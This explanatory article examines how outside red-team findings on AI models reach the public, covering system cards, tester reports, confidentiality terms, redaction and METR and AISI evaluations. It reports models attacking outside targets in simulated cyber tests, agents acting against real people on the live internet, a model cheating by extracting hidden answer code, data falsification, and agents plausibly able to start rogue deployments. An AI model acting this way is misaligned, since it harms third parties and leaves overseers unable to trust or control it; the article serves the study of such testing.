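# Public Disclosure of External Red-Team Findings on AI Models

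## What is external red teaming, and how do its findings become public?

External red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model by people outside the company that built it, who look for harmful behavior or weak safeguards. A safeguard is anything that should stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, such as trained refusals, filters or account bans. A finding is the result of such a test, whether the testers found a failed safeguard, a dangerous ability or neither. Almost all readers know the test only through an account from the company, the tester, a government or a journalist, and these accounts can differ a good deal even when all are accurate.

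### The GPT-6 Astra case

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pre-deployment evaluation of it. AISI gave the model a hard cybersecurity exercise with a defined target, in a fully simulated environment where other language models played the computers and the people. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. AISI wanted to see whether the model would keep to its target or attack outsiders, in particular through a supply-chain attack, which slips malicious code into software the target depends on. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, so the test measured what the model attempts when they don't block it.

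OpenAI gave the first public account on release day in a system card, the report a company publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, usually at release (some companies call it a model card). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes AISI's result deep in the document. The model had attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 once the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. OpenAI also reported AISI's main doubt, which was that the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that its surroundings were fake, and nobody knew how far that affected its behavior.

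AISI published its own account 25 days later, in a short post and a technical report. The team had made the simulation more realistic after earlier testing. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that Astra now tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. They also tested two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

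The AISI section of the card doesn't include that comparison. The omission matters because, at the top of the same card, OpenAI called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope." Both findings can be true, since OpenAI relied on its own tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, while AISI tested one narrow and tempting situation with the filters off. AISI may not even have had the comparison by release day. But someone who read only the card in early September could not have known that a government tester would rank the two models in the opposite order on this behavior.

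The press reported the story within a day. On the technology site The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) carefully noted that the attacks were simulated, that the filters were off and that the model may have recognized the simulation. AISI had a language model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on what tends to bring out the behavior, and ran each one five times. The 29% is therefore a share of runs in situations that AISI designed to provoke an attack, not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary work. Even for those situations, it could be too low, since some runs hit their limit before the model had finished trying, or too high, if the model attacked because it believed the targets were fake. Souly and colleagues think this belief may explain some of the attacks, but they still call the behavior concerning.

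### From war games to language models

Red teaming has military roots. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century and the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government. By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union and "blue team" for the side that played the United States. After the intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army created a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach officers to challenge their own side's assumptions.

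Computer security then borrowed the term. A red team there models an adversary and works out where that adversary could get in, whereas in a penetration test hired experts look for vulnerabilities in a particular system. With generative AI, the term has broadened again and now often means provoking a model into giving answers it shouldn't. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes its meaning as still fuzzy. AISI filed its Astra post under "Red Team," although language models wrote the scenarios and played most of the roles.

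Unlike most ordinary software, a model can respond differently to the same request each time, which affects what a disclosure can show. It may refuse a request in one run and answer it in another, so AISI ran each scenario five times. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want anyone who reports a flaw in a model's outputs to include how often the bad output appears.

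Many flaws also have no single fix. A programmer can often fix a software vulnerability by changing the faulty lines, then confirm that the fix worked. With a model, a company can retrain, add a filter or ban accounts, but each step may reduce the problem without eliminating it. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to Astra's instructions stating that anything not on the list was out of scope, attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Fixes can also be hard to verify. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that AISI needed six hours to develop a method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

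It can also be unclear whom to tell about a flaw, because flaws often carry over from one company's model to another's, and a flaw in a model that other firms build on also affects their products. At an October 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said his routine with AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). He had started out in penetration testing, which has rules about whom to notify and when.

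Some security people at the same workshop thought the contrast was overstated. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software ones. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. That seems right for the software around a model, but such practices help less with a result like Astra's, where there is no faulty line of code to correct.

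### Who does the testing

Longpre and Appel arrange evaluations by their distance from the company. The company's own staff do first-party (in-house) testing, contracted testers do second-party testing, and people who have no contract with the company do third-party research. There are gray areas between these categories, and people use the labels loosely. AISI calls itself a third-party evaluator, although it tests unreleased models by arrangement with their makers. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI likewise counted partnerships with government institutes as third-party assessments.

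Invited testers are outside people or organizations that test with the company's permission, usually under a contract, while uninvited researchers test publicly available models without any agreement with the developer. Invited testers can get more access, but the company sets the limits. AISI could read Astra's full chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and could run the model without its cyber filters. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, had three days with Astra and had to use GPT-5.5 for one comparison because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

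Uninvited researchers choose their own questions but have only the access a customer has. They also face legal risk because a company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. This risk has led to calls for safe harbor, in which companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

### Findings, benchmark scores and incidents

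A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score from AISI's testing on expert-level cyber tasks. With five tries at each task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them, plus or minus 12.9 points, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4, plus or minus 19.8. Such scores let readers compare models, though the margins here are wide.

A red-team finding is often closer to a proof that a model can be made to misbehave. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that expert red teaming gives deeper insight than automated tests but covers less ground, and that the institute's experts usually try each scenario only once. A single success establishes that a weakness exists but gives very little information about how often it occurs. The Astra test is somewhere between a red-team exercise and a benchmark, since it checks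 whether the model can be made to misbehave and also counts how often it does.

A failure to find anything is even weaker evidence. Apollo saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because the model's reasoning often contained remarks about being evaluated and Apollo had little time. Results also depend on what the testers were looking for. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the research group FAR.AI said his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

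An incident affects real people and systems. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems during a cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet, which turned the test into an incident. AISI then based the Astra evaluation on this case and similar ones, but designed it so that no real people or systems were within the agents' reach.

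### How the practice grew, 2023 to 2026

Two early milestones in external red teaming came in 2023. In March, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 that described the work of more than 50 outside experts. The testers included a team from the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and reviews companies' risk reports. In August, more than 2,000 people attacked models from eight companies at a public event with White House backing, held at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas.

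Governments became involved in red teaming in autumn 2023. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the US government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its testing team in November 2023. Within about a year, it had published results on four models and run several pre-release tests.

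By 2026, contracts with specialist evaluators were common. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 has separate passages on tests by AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, Apollo and the security company Irregular. For Astra, OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests whether hidden instructions in outside material can hijack a model.

### Five routes to the public

Findings usually first become public in the company's system card, where the company summarizes what outsiders found. Some companies also publish periodic risk reports, which cover the risks of their models and their safety measures and are not tied to a single release.

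An invited tester may publish its own report, as METR does and AISI did with Astra, if its agreement with the company allows that.

Researchers can publish their findings independently, in a paper or on a website. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI announced that it had broken the safeguards on two companies' models for under $300 each, but had not broken those on two other companies' models in its tests.

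Government reports are a fourth route. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results across companies and states that AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, has run its own adversarial test.

The last route is the press, which mostly relays findings from the other four but sometimes does its own testing. The routes can overlap, as with AISI's Astra report, which came from both a tester and a government. Most people who heard of it probably did so through a news story.

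### Four questions for any disclosure

Findings can become public through the developer or the tester. OpenAI summarized AISI's findings in the Astra card, and AISI gave its own account on September 28. Some testers can't do that because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information.

The two Astra accounts agreed on the behavior but differed on the comparison with older models. Such differences sometimes come from redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication. There can be good reasons to redact, such as keeping an attack method out of circulation. Outside readers can't judge those reasons, so some testers add a redaction summary statement, in which they say publicly whether the removed material mattered to their conclusions.

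A finding published on release day reaches customers before they depend on the model, but one published a month later may not. Delay can also protect people. Under responsible disclosure, the developer hears about a flaw before the public does, so that it can fix the flaw first. The date someone reads a system card can matter too, because the card may change after release. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

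Red-team findings can be disclosed to different audiences. Biden's order sent red-team results to the government but not to the public. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination center that would pass a flaw report to every affected developer, host and agency, and to the public after a delay. The choice of audience affects accountability, which requires a company to explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A regulator with the full report and legal powers can do all of that, while a customer with a two-paragraph summary can at most switch to another company.

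## What do company system cards say about outside testing?

A company writes its own system card, so it decides how much space to give outside testing and where to put it. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models start with an executive summary, then cover the company's evaluations by subject. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, the subjects in the summary include biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, hacking, harmful requests from ordinary users, and the model's behavior as an agent (carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision).

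Results from outside testing can appear almost anywhere in this structure. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has a separate "External testing" section on page 11. Its June card for Claude Mythos 5 includes an outside result under agent safety, reporting that the model had the best score so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). To find all the outside results, a reader has to go through the whole document, as with AISI's results in the Astra card.

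### What a reader needs to know about a test

To judge an outside test, a reader needs to know who ran it, which version of the model the testers used, how long they had it, what access they had, what they found, and what the company did about it.

Which version of a model testers use can change what a result means. Testers often work on a model without some of its safeguards, as AISI did with Astra. For one test of Opus 5.5, on running a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. The result is informative about the model's abilities, but customers use a different version. Testers may also get an early snapshot. METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but explained that its observations dated from September 23, nearly seven weeks earlier, and concerned a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report.

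The company's changes are often the hardest part to trace, as AISI found with GPT-5.5's safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. This clearly links a disclosure to a company's judgment, though the change was to the risk estimate and not the model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), citing the model's capabilities without mentioning any outside finding.

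### Claude Opus 5.5: Anthropic's summary and METR's

On September 22, Anthropic published a launch page and a *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) posted a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation on its own site. METR had drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final wording, so the same text appears in both places. It is more useful to compare METR's text with the card's executive summary, where Anthropic described the testing in its own words.

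Both texts deal with whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models do much of the research might advance faster than it can check the results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

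In the executive summary, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. It then added one sentence about outside testing: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It described its evaluation as preliminary and gave details that the executive summary leaves out. METR had API access for 10 business days, which let it send the model requests much as a software developer would. Its five tasks included a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

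METR didn't try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies, and it didn't assess the model's alignment.

The first limit affects how to read Anthropic's sentence, because the "determination" in the executive summary includes a claim about the doubling of progress, which the threshold measures. METR had said that its work wasn't meant to verify such claims. "Consistent with" can still be accurate if METR found nothing that contradicted Anthropic, but a hurried reader could easily think that an outside group had checked the threshold and agreed.

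The second limit matters for the launch page. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as external testers, then reports in the next sentence that Opus 5.5 was the company's strongest model so far on its own automated alignment test. Both statements are accurate, but together they could suggest that METR had also examined alignment.

### How much "consistent" can cover

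Anthropic had used nearly the same wording in the June card for Mythos 5, where it said that the model was well below the level of its human engineers at AI research and that METR's testing was consistent with that conclusion. METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success.

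METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. This is a weaker claim than Anthropic's, because a model could be unable to fully automate such projects and still be close to an engineer's level on much of the work. METR also said that its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. However, METR did call its results "consistent with" roughly on-trend progress, so Anthropic's use of the word was only a slight stretch.

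Anthropic again reported that external testing by METR had produced consistent findings for Mythos 5.1. But METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with a small number of its own tests. Outsiders who read a company's data critically can usefully catch errors in its reasoning. Their assessment is much weaker as independent confirmation, because if the company's numbers are wrong, their conclusion may be wrong as well.

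Later in the year METR got much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 had been low. It also thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date, two months before the Opus 5.5 card. The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the pace of research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

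Cotra, who works at METR, read that report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This was her own opinion, and she hadn't worked on the project or seen the unredacted version. By then, Anthropic had stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

None of this proves that the September card was wrong. Anthropic had written only that its internal measures didn't show a *sustained* doubling, and the pace may have picked up between September and November. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. It seems clear, though, that 10 days of API access couldn't have settled the question, because the most informative evidence was inside the company, and a tester who can only send requests to a model can't reach it.

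### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing number

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a one-line summary can leave out. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes successfully half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

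The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating. When it counted them as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. When METR excluded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. It didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

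METR nevertheless concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the conclusion again depended partly on OpenAI's data.

METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. METR therefore thought the company would probably notice worse behavior. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. By METR's reasoning, a card that reported only a falling rate of bad behavior would not necessarily be good news.

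### Who gets access, and for how long

The best-documented outside tests from June to November 2026 differed widely in access and had quite different weak points:

| Model | Tester | Access and time | Main limit on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Full reasoning, with cyber filters off | The model may have recognized the simulation |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | Three days | Little time, and the model often remarked on being evaluated |
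| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final version, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | Cheating made the main measurement unreliable |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | API access and a little information from Anthropic | Tasks too easy to set an upper limit |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days, with visible reasoning | Relied mainly on Anthropic's information |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days, five tasks | No check of thresholds or alignment |
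| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | API access and some information from Anthropic | Tested an early snapshot |

Even the clearest of these figures give only a rough idea of how much work the testers did. Ten business days of access could mean one person running scripts in the evenings or a whole team working full time.

METR's partnerships are also concentrated in two companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports on model evaluations since March 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. The list leaves out the Mythos evaluations, and METR says that xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, has also given it access. Google has used other testers. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced that AISI had received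 early access and that Apollo and several other firms had made independent assessments.

### Late and missing cards

Companies sometimes release a model weeks before its system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish a card until April 16, saying it considered the first release experimental. The card was six pages long and at first didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a public safety pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked its models.

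OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without one, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for this. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a card until August 20.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both relied on a label the company had chosen itself. A label such as "experimental" may describe a product fairly, but it makes little difference to people already using the model. Those who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks faced whatever risks it had without a card to consult.

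Google and xAI both published system cards more quickly later in 2025. In November, Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch, along with a separate report under its safety framework, and xAI released a card with Grok 4.1.

### How long should a card be?

Google published its card for Gemini 3 Pro on time but was still criticized. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted that brief card with the 150 pages Anthropic published for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's cards fall between these extremes. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI doesn't produce the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic does, and that its card for GPT-5.5 seemed "stingy" after Anthropic's latest ones.

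Shorter cards can save effort when a company releases several similar models in a row. Google describes its model cards as a source of essential information, and in 2025 it planned to publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, although this means early users have to wait for the details. Shorter cards can also protect confidential information. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November assessment were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR considers it very reasonable for a company to check outside reports for sensitive intellectual property.

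Long cards are a problem for readers too, because few people will read 150 pages. Most will depend on the executive summary, and the one for Opus 5.5 has a single sentence on the outside testing of AI research. By contrast, METR's whole summary for Mythos 5 covers the tasks, the model's successes and failures, the conclusion and the reasons to doubt it in about 300 words. Critics of short cards are right that companies leave out too much, but the worst omissions are often details that would take only a line or two.

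### Standards and scores

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues propose a standard for what companies should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A company following the standard would explain, among other things, how the test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities and how the results affected the company's conclusions. The reporting template is three pages long, which suggests that a system card can be complete without being very long. But STREAM covers only one area of risk, and it applies to evaluations run by anyone, not specifically to outside testing.

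*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already found among the 12. The scores cover what companies promise to do, so they can't show whether a particular system card reported its outside tests fully. But most of the companies hadn't defined in numbers how much risk they would accept, which makes it hard for a system card's reader to tell whether a finding should have delayed a release.

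The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, is broader. It scores each developer on 100 indicators, worth one point each, that range from training data and computing power to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the researchers added indicators and included some companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

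A low score on this index doesn't necessarily mean a poor system card, since a company can describe its safety tests at length and still keep its training data secret. IBM's result suggests that other companies could publish much of what they withhold. But IBM is not racing to build the most capable models, so it probably has less to lose by being open.

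## Who decides what an invited tester may publish?

An invited tester can publish findings that a system card leaves out only if its contract with the company allows it. Companies rarely publish these contracts, but OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from some of its agreements with groups that test models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual testers may have negotiated different terms.

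### Access, time and payment

By default, OpenAI gives testers models it intends to release. When a safety question requires more, it may provide a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Some testers can also read the model's reasoning. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI said that METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5.

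OpenAI also tries to influence how outsiders test. It sends them advice on getting the best performance out of its models, and it asks those who measure abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. It has a good technical reason, since a model with poor tools can look much weaker than it is. Testers can still add their own set-ups, but the company under test has helped choose the procedure.

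The published excerpts don't cover how long testers get access, although a short period, such as Apollo's three days with Astra, limits what anyone can find. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that a hard deadline can discourage testers from following up something unexpected, because they might not finish what they had planned. They recommend that testers work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

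OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors, with money or free use of its models, and promises that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors refuse the money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing for other tests. It discloses which arrangement applies.

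Even when companies are banned from paying for good results, testers still hope to be hired again, and Charnock and colleagues think this could lead them to soften their findings. A proposal on Tech Policy Press would have the leading companies pay into a common assessment fund, which should make testers less dependent on any one company. METR relies on donors instead. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donors can't provide access to unreleased models, so even a well-funded tester needs the companies' goodwill.

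### Confidentiality and approval

OpenAI's testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. In one excerpt, OpenAI defines confidential information to include the terms of the agreement, the testers' own work product, and almost anything they learn about its business and technology. Testers who have signed this can't tell readers what they agreed to unless OpenAI permits it or the terms are already public.

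The same agreement gives testers a right to use their work in research and academic publications, provided the use isn't commercial. Testers need OpenAI's written permission to reveal confidential information, and they must submit their text for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure."

In the post, OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are reasonable grounds, but the clause doesn't limit OpenAI to them, and the excerpts set no deadline for its answer. Under these terms, OpenAI could refuse because a finding was embarrassing, or delay its answer until the finding was out of date. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after its review. These show that testers can get approval, but readers can't tell how many reports OpenAI refused or testers never submitted.

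OpenAI treats a model's outputs as confidential if the model is "non-public," meaning that OpenAI hasn't released that model, or that particular version of it, by the time the tester wants to publish. A tester who worked on the version that customers get can wait for the launch. But OpenAI may never release an early snapshot or a helpful-only model, so results from those can stay confidential long after the launch. These results are often the most informative, because they indicate what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

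Another excerpt is less restrictive, allowing researchers to publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from the generally available version of OpenAI's technology. Most of the duty of confidentiality also ends after two years, except for trade secrets. That is still a long time in this field. A tester who learned something confidential about OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 could not discuss it until December 2026.

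Testers add secrecy of their own, partly to keep the companies' trust. METR (2026) describes a system with six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. If neither METR nor the developer publishes anything, some of METR's staff may never learn about the test.

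### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

An early dispute over these duties concerned GPT-4. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, tested an early version for OpenAI in autumn 2022. He described the testing publicly in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

By his account, the first version he tested would help with almost anything, and the safeguards in a later version were easy to get around. He thought the red-teaming project was too small for what he was seeing. He talked to a few people he trusted outside the company, then took his worries to a member of OpenAI's board, who hadn't tried the model. The board member later told him they had heard he had been indiscreet, and he lost his place on the red team.

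This is only Labenz's account, and OpenAI seems not to have given its own in public. He also credited the company with a more careful launch than he had feared. If his account is right, confidentiality not only kept findings from the public but also made it risky for a worried tester to ask anyone else whether his worries were reasonable.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws, but its rules can bar participants from publishing findings they would otherwise be free to share. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak (a single attack that works across many requests) for GPT-5's biological safeguards. It chose participants through applications and invitations, and its non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

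The bounty agreement covered findings of every kind, not just working attacks on biological safeguards, where secrecy makes sense. A participant therefore couldn't announce that the safeguards had failed, or that they had held up against weeks of effort. Because GPT-5 was already available to the public, the same person could have tested it uninvited, with some legal risk, and kept control over what to publish. Joining the bounty gave them a chance at the prize and permission to test, but it let OpenAI control whether their findings became public.

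### Terms at other companies

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public terms of programs that give researchers free credits or model access, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. None of the commercial programs published its rules on what researchers may publish. Adan and colleagues couldn't get the terms of red-team contracts, which are separate from these programs, but the programs' publication rules would still matter to a researcher deciding whether to apply.

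Anthropic's terms are easier to trace, because METR describes them in its reviews of the company's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes after its comments, but their conclusions stayed the same. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

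Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed narrower limits. As Charnock and colleagues summarize them, a company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. This would clearly improve on a veto, but "commercially sensitive" is still a wide category, since much of the best evidence about how fast a company's research is moving would also interest its competitors.

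Google DeepMind's safety framework commits it to using external evaluations "as appropriate," which lets the company decide when to use them. The most detailed account of terms that Google has accepted comes from a METR project that also involved three of Google's competitors.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

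Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information, partly through a detailed questionnaire METR designed, about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. Because the assessment covered whole companies, it could include models that customers had never seen, and its timing didn't depend on a product launch.

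METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as notice and stated that it was not asking for approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement, because some companies had previously required it to submit certain reports for approval. But each company had two other powers.

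A company in the pilot could leave for any reason, without any announcement, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave their approval, so a company that disliked what it read could still have left quietly, which gave it leverage in any argument about redactions.

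The companies could also redact or anonymize their own non-public information. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not flag individually.

METR acknowledged that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It needed a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It also admitted that it had sometimes left out a claim that would have made a company look bad, when it couldn't firmly defend the claim and the point had little bearing on its main assessment.

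Dropping a claim that one can't defend is good editing, but METR's explanation doesn't show whether it would have been equally strict with a weak claim that was favorable to a company. The missing comparisons seem a bigger loss. A regulator or a large customer would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents worst, and METR was probably better placed to judge this than any other outsider.

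A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of this pilot. It may be less true now, because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies and would find it awkward to be seen backing out.

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability." In its *Progress Report* (2026), it told supporters that the result was the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. Both descriptions can be right, because METR had more access and editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies.

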